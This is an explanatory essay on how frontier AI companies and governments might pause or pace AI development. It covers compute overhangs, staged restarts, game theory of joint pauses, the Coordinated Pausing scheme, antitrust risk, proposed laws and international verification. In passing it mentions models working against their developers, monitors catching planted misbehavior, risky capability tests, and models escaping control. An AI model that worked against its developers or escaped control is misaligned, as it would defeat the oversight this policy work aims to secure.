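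Using compute to serve customers brings in revenue but doesn't remove the overhang, because the company can move the chips back to research when the limit ends and use the revenue to buy more in the meantime. Long contracts with customers would help, because the company would have to break them to reclaim the chips quickly. Using the chips for safety research doesn't remove the overhang either, but it produces results that make the restart safer.

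The AI Futures Project worries most about spare chips under an international agreement, which could last for years or decades. It compares them to "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. For such an agreement, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would apparently lose their chips in a collapse. It considers this less important for a domestic slowdown, which would be much shorter.

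### Restarting in steps

A large overhang can make people afraid to end a pause, and temporary bans sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became a complete phase-out. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers pacing because it lets people choose the speed as they go. Ending a pause in stages also lets them choose the speed.

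Suppose that after the pause at month 12, companies are allowed to make only two months' worth of progress at a time, and that each step takes three months of training, testing and outside review. Progress would then be two thirds of its normal speed. AI would become dangerous in month 42, and the last stretch would take nine months instead of six. The companies would still have their stored-up chips and methods, but could not use them all at once.

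Three months is only a planning figure, and each step should depend on safety results. Before allowing the next step, outside evaluators could require that the company's monitors catch nearly all the misbehavior that testers plant, and that nobody has found the current model working against its developers. The AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk would work similarly, because a company could speed up only while assessors judged its risk low enough.

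The company with the largest stock of stored-up progress would gain the most from skipping a step, so its evaluators would have to watch its chips more closely after the pause than during it. Before each step, they should also check that the company's security is good enough for the next model, because a thief could improve a stolen model without waiting for safety results.

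## Getting rival companies to slow down together

Most of the measures above slow a company down, and a company that slows down while its rivals don't may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning that a single company that breaks ranks could endanger everyone, however careful the others are.

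### A game with two companies

Imagine two companies that must each decide whether to pause or keep racing, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, and show what each outcome is worth to a company:

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, both companies like a joint pause best. But if a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only if *p* is above two thirds. Two companies that both want a pause, but are each only 60% sure the other will pause, will both keep racing.

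A joint pause is harder to arrange when more companies are involved. Six companies signed the White House Accord. If one company that keeps racing is enough to ruin the pause, and the companies decide independently, each has to be about 92% sure that each of the other five will pause before agreeing to pause itself.

Monitoring can supply that confidence. Suppose a company starts out 50% sure that its only rival has paused. An evaluator inside the rival would have an 80% chance of catching it if it were racing, and would never accuse it falsely. After a clean report, the probability that the rival has paused rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%, which is enough.

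If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A company then does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival has paused, so more information about the rival doesn't help. Deterring cheating requires a penalty. The payoff from racing alone is now 1 higher than the payoff from a joint pause, so with an 80% chance of detection, the penalty must be greater than 1.25.

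The rival's threat to start racing again may be a sufficient penalty, since a renewed race would cut the cheater's payoff from 5 to 2. But this works only if the evaluators raise the alarm before the cheater is too far ahead to catch. If AI research becomes very fast, a delay of a few weeks could be too long, and the penalty would then have to come from a government.

Nobody knows the real payoffs, and they depend partly on what executives believe. A chief executive who fears that an unrestrained race will end in catastrophe might value that race at 1 instead of 2, and would then pause if the rival were more than 50% likely to pause too. One who expects that the first company to reach some level of AI will dominate the market would value racing alone at well above 4.

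### The Coordinated Pausing scheme

The most detailed plan for stopping together dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for GovAI with five steps:

1. Companies or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too.
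4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer. Ideally a third party oversees this.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett left open what makes two models "similar". The leading companies all build general-purpose agents by much the same methods, so a broad definition would stop the whole industry, while a narrow one might stop only the company that reported the problem.

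The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | How other companies find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Published test results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each company |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | The other companies, through penalties in a contract | The companies together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor, shared by all, tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
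| Legal requirement | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least. They doubted that companies would sign a pausing agreement, and noted that a company could break one and pay the fine, although a fine tied to revenue might be large enough to deter it. They thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance between effectiveness and what companies might accept, but they wanted a law eventually.

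In 2023, the only organization named as able to serve as the mutual auditor was ARC Evals, now called METR. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has announced that it would stop if METR found a danger at the other. The proposal to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once would also rule out a single shared auditor. Several auditors could share the job, but they would have to agree on what counts as failure.

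The pauses of summer 2026 only partly followed the plan. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training after their own incidents, but no rule required other companies to stop.

Alaga and Schuett raised many of the objections themselves. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a company that was behind might do the same to catch up. They suggest open testing and whistleblower protection as remedies. Another objection is that the tests themselves can be dangerous, because testers try to bring out the behavior they fear. OpenAI's hacking test has since shown that this is a serious problem. The scheme could also give people a false sense of security, though Alaga and Schuett considered this worry overblown because few experts would rely on a single safeguard.

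### What antitrust law allows

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks much like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work.

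Alaga and Schuett, who say they aren't antitrust experts, suggest several ways to reduce the risk. The table combines their advice with general principles of competition law:

| What the companies do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Agree on prices, release dates or how fast to improve their models | High |
| Punish a company that refuses to join | High |
| Exchange unpublished product plans | High |
| Agree to pause together if a model fails a safety test | Considerable without government permission |
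| Warn each other about a dangerous capability, without discussing what to do | Lower |
| Let a shared auditor pass on the news that a model has failed | Lower |
| Announce their own stopping rules independently | Low |
| Lobby together for a law that slows everyone | Low |

A precedent for sharing warnings dates from 2014, when the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

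A company can rely on its rivals' promise to pause only if the promise names a limit, a date and a penalty. Those details also make the agreement legally risky, because a plaintiff could use them as evidence in court.

Even vague promises have led to a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, contains no leaked documents, and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't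 wait for a waiver, which they cite as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement. American courts don't treat companies as conspirators merely because they act alike, and several executives praising the same essay, without naming a pace, falls well short of a contract. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, may have helped the plaintiffs' case more by confirming that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

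Congress could make some of this legal. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill to create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). An exemption that narrow probably wouldn't cover an agreement on pace. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favorable answer wouldn't prevent consumers from suing.

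An exemption would only allow the two companies in the game to talk and reach an agreement. That may be enough if both prefer a joint pause, but it wouldn't restrain a company that would rather race alone. A law ordering every frontier company to slow down would address both problems, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust waiver "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, says a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Congress could partly address these objections by making the waiver cover only named safety limits and requiring that a government official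 attend the talks and that any agreements be published.

### Where the companies stand

In the second step of Amodei's September plan, frontier companies in democracies would set common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

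Three of his main rivals backed him the same day. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies need to control the pace of frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, adds that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, but that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to these companies, had disagreed two days earlier.

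Altman and Amodei mean different things by pacing. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have costs. This slowdown would be a side effect of safety work and could be very small. Amodei wants to limit the rate of progress itself.

OpenAI moved closer to Amodei's position on November 30, the day of his second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The essay referred to perplexity as a measure of progress. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

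The dismissal seems too harsh, since OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But the proposal has a serious gap. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that OpenAI names no government role or enforcement, whereas Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. The omission is odd because OpenAI wrote in its June blueprint for a federal law that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one company.

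None of these companies has publicly accepted a joint limit on how fast they develop AI that a rival, an auditor or a government could enforce. Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run do restrict it, but it adopted both on its own and can end them without anyone else's agreement.

### Laws and accords that could give promises force

California's SB 53 already gives companies' promises some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that broke its own stopping rule could be breaking the law. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models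 released in 2026 used fewer, so the law's requirements for individual models may not apply to them.

The European Union's code of practice is stricter on paper. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge the most serious risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Fines under the act for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars or more for a frontier company. But the companies still judge the risks themselves, and European regulators have much less power over a model that never goes on the market.

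The White House Accord has no penalties. Six companies signed it in September 2026 and committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still become more useful if the White House makes it binding, which it was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

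Anthropic used to support mainly transparency laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois, but The Decoder reported that Amodei no longer thinks these are enough. His November essay sets out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
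3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Of the items on the list, the power to block training matters most for a pause. Parekh thinks that this power and the fifth principle together come close to requiring a license to train. A company that expected the government to stop any rival's dangerous run would also have less reason to start its own.

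Under the fifth principle, Amodei would hold back models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, instead of capping research compute. But thresholds depend on capability tests, which become unreliable just as models get dangerous, while chip-hours can be counted the same way whatever the model can do. A law could reasonably use both capability thresholds and compute caps.

The US government can already force AI companies to hold back products. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh. But holding back a product is easier than stopping a training run, because everyone can see whether the product is on sale.

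Congress has several proposals before it. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes two of them. The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and OpenAI's blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. A federal law could weaken the rules if it overrode stricter state ones, so Amodei wants it to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz strongly agrees, and both want companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules.

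Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so new binding rules may well come from the states first.

### Whether pacing protects the companies already ahead

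Gomez fears that shared standards would concentrate power in a handful of labs in one country. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies have since delayed some training, which partly answers him, but outsiders have confirmed little about the delays.

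Whether a limit protects the leading companies depends largely on its form. A ceiling on capability stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. A limit on the rate of improvement, such as a waiting period, tends to keep companies in the same order. Audits and security take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's. Gomez therefore has more reason to fear Amodei's speed limit than a ceiling of the kind OpenAI has suggested.

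Lawmakers could reduce the harm to competition by exempting companies well behind the frontier and by paying for audits from a fund to which the largest companies contribute most. An exemption would have to end before a smaller company reached dangerous capabilities, or companies could use it to race toward those capabilities without following the rules.

It also matters who sets and enforces the limit. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and the law he proposes would bind Anthropic too.

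### The American lead

Sacks and other critics in Silicon Valley also argue that an American slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei agrees that this limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slow down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. The AI Futures Project estimated a lead of four to eight months, which would allow only a short slowdown.

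In 2023 Alaga and Schuett gave three reasons to think this worry was exaggerated: the pauses would be short, American export controls kept the best chips from Chinese companies, and those companies had little incentive to build frontier models because they feared displeasing the Communist Party. The third reason is much less convincing now, but the second still has some merit. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

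Amodei would extend the American lead over China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centers, and preventing theft and distillation. He backs three bills for this purpose, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and Mowshowitz supports them too. If the bills worked, American companies could slow down for longer without losing their lead.

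The same measures could make an agreement with China harder to reach. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. However, those treaties set roughly equal limits, while he wants the United States to keep its advantage in chips. China would have to decide whether an uncontrolled race is worse than second place. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China shared the American companies' second thoughts.

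Leaving China out also has drawbacks. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies would lack legitimacy and find verification harder. It also argues that a weapon designed with a frontier model, or a model that escapes control, would threaten both members and non-members. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the coordination a slowdown needs is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

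### What other countries could verify

Amodei ranked four possible agreements with rival governments by how hard they would be to reach. The second column suggests how the other side might check each one:

| Agreement, from most to least feasible | How another country could check it |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow, dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Test released models for help with weapons; secret government use would be very hard to detect |
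| Test models before release | Let a shared international body run the tests; models that nobody releases would escape it |
| Limit the speed of recursive self-improvement | Inspect the companies' internal records of which models did which research |
| Slow or pause AI development overall | Count chips, measure electricity use and inspect data centers |

An agreement that is easier to negotiate may be harder to verify. Checking a limit on the speed of AI development requires the most intrusive access to companies, because a model helping with research looks from the outside like one serving customers. A full pause is a much bigger commitment for a government, but inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off without reading any company's code.

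Outsiders can learn some things without any agreement. Satellite images can show large data centers under construction. Anyone can download and test Chinese models with public weights to learn roughly how capable China's companies were when they released those models. But outsiders can't see which models those companies use internally or how they divide their chips between research and serving customers.

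Perfect verification may not be necessary if no country is close to dangerous capabilities. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that producing enough material for one bomb would take at least a year, which gave other countries time to notice and respond. An AI agreement could likewise keep every country a known length of time away from a capability they all consider too dangerous.

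The time a country would need to reach the dangerous capability after breaking the agreement has to be longer than detection and response combined. Suppose inspectors need two months to discover a violation and governments need four more to act on it. At the normal pace of progress, a limit that keeps every country 12 months from the capability would leave six months to spare. A country that had stored up enough chips and methods to move twice as fast would need only six months, leaving no margin. The agreement would therefore have to limit those stocks as well as the models.

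The United States would also have to stop first, at the 12-month mark, and wait for China to catch up. It would give up its lead in models but not in chips.

Iran's case was easier because physicists can calculate how long a given set of centrifuges takes to enrich uranium. No such calculation exists for AI. Governments would have to agree on which capability is too dangerous and how much work remains before anyone has it. If they thought the capability was 12 months away when it was five, a violator could develop it before the others had finished responding.
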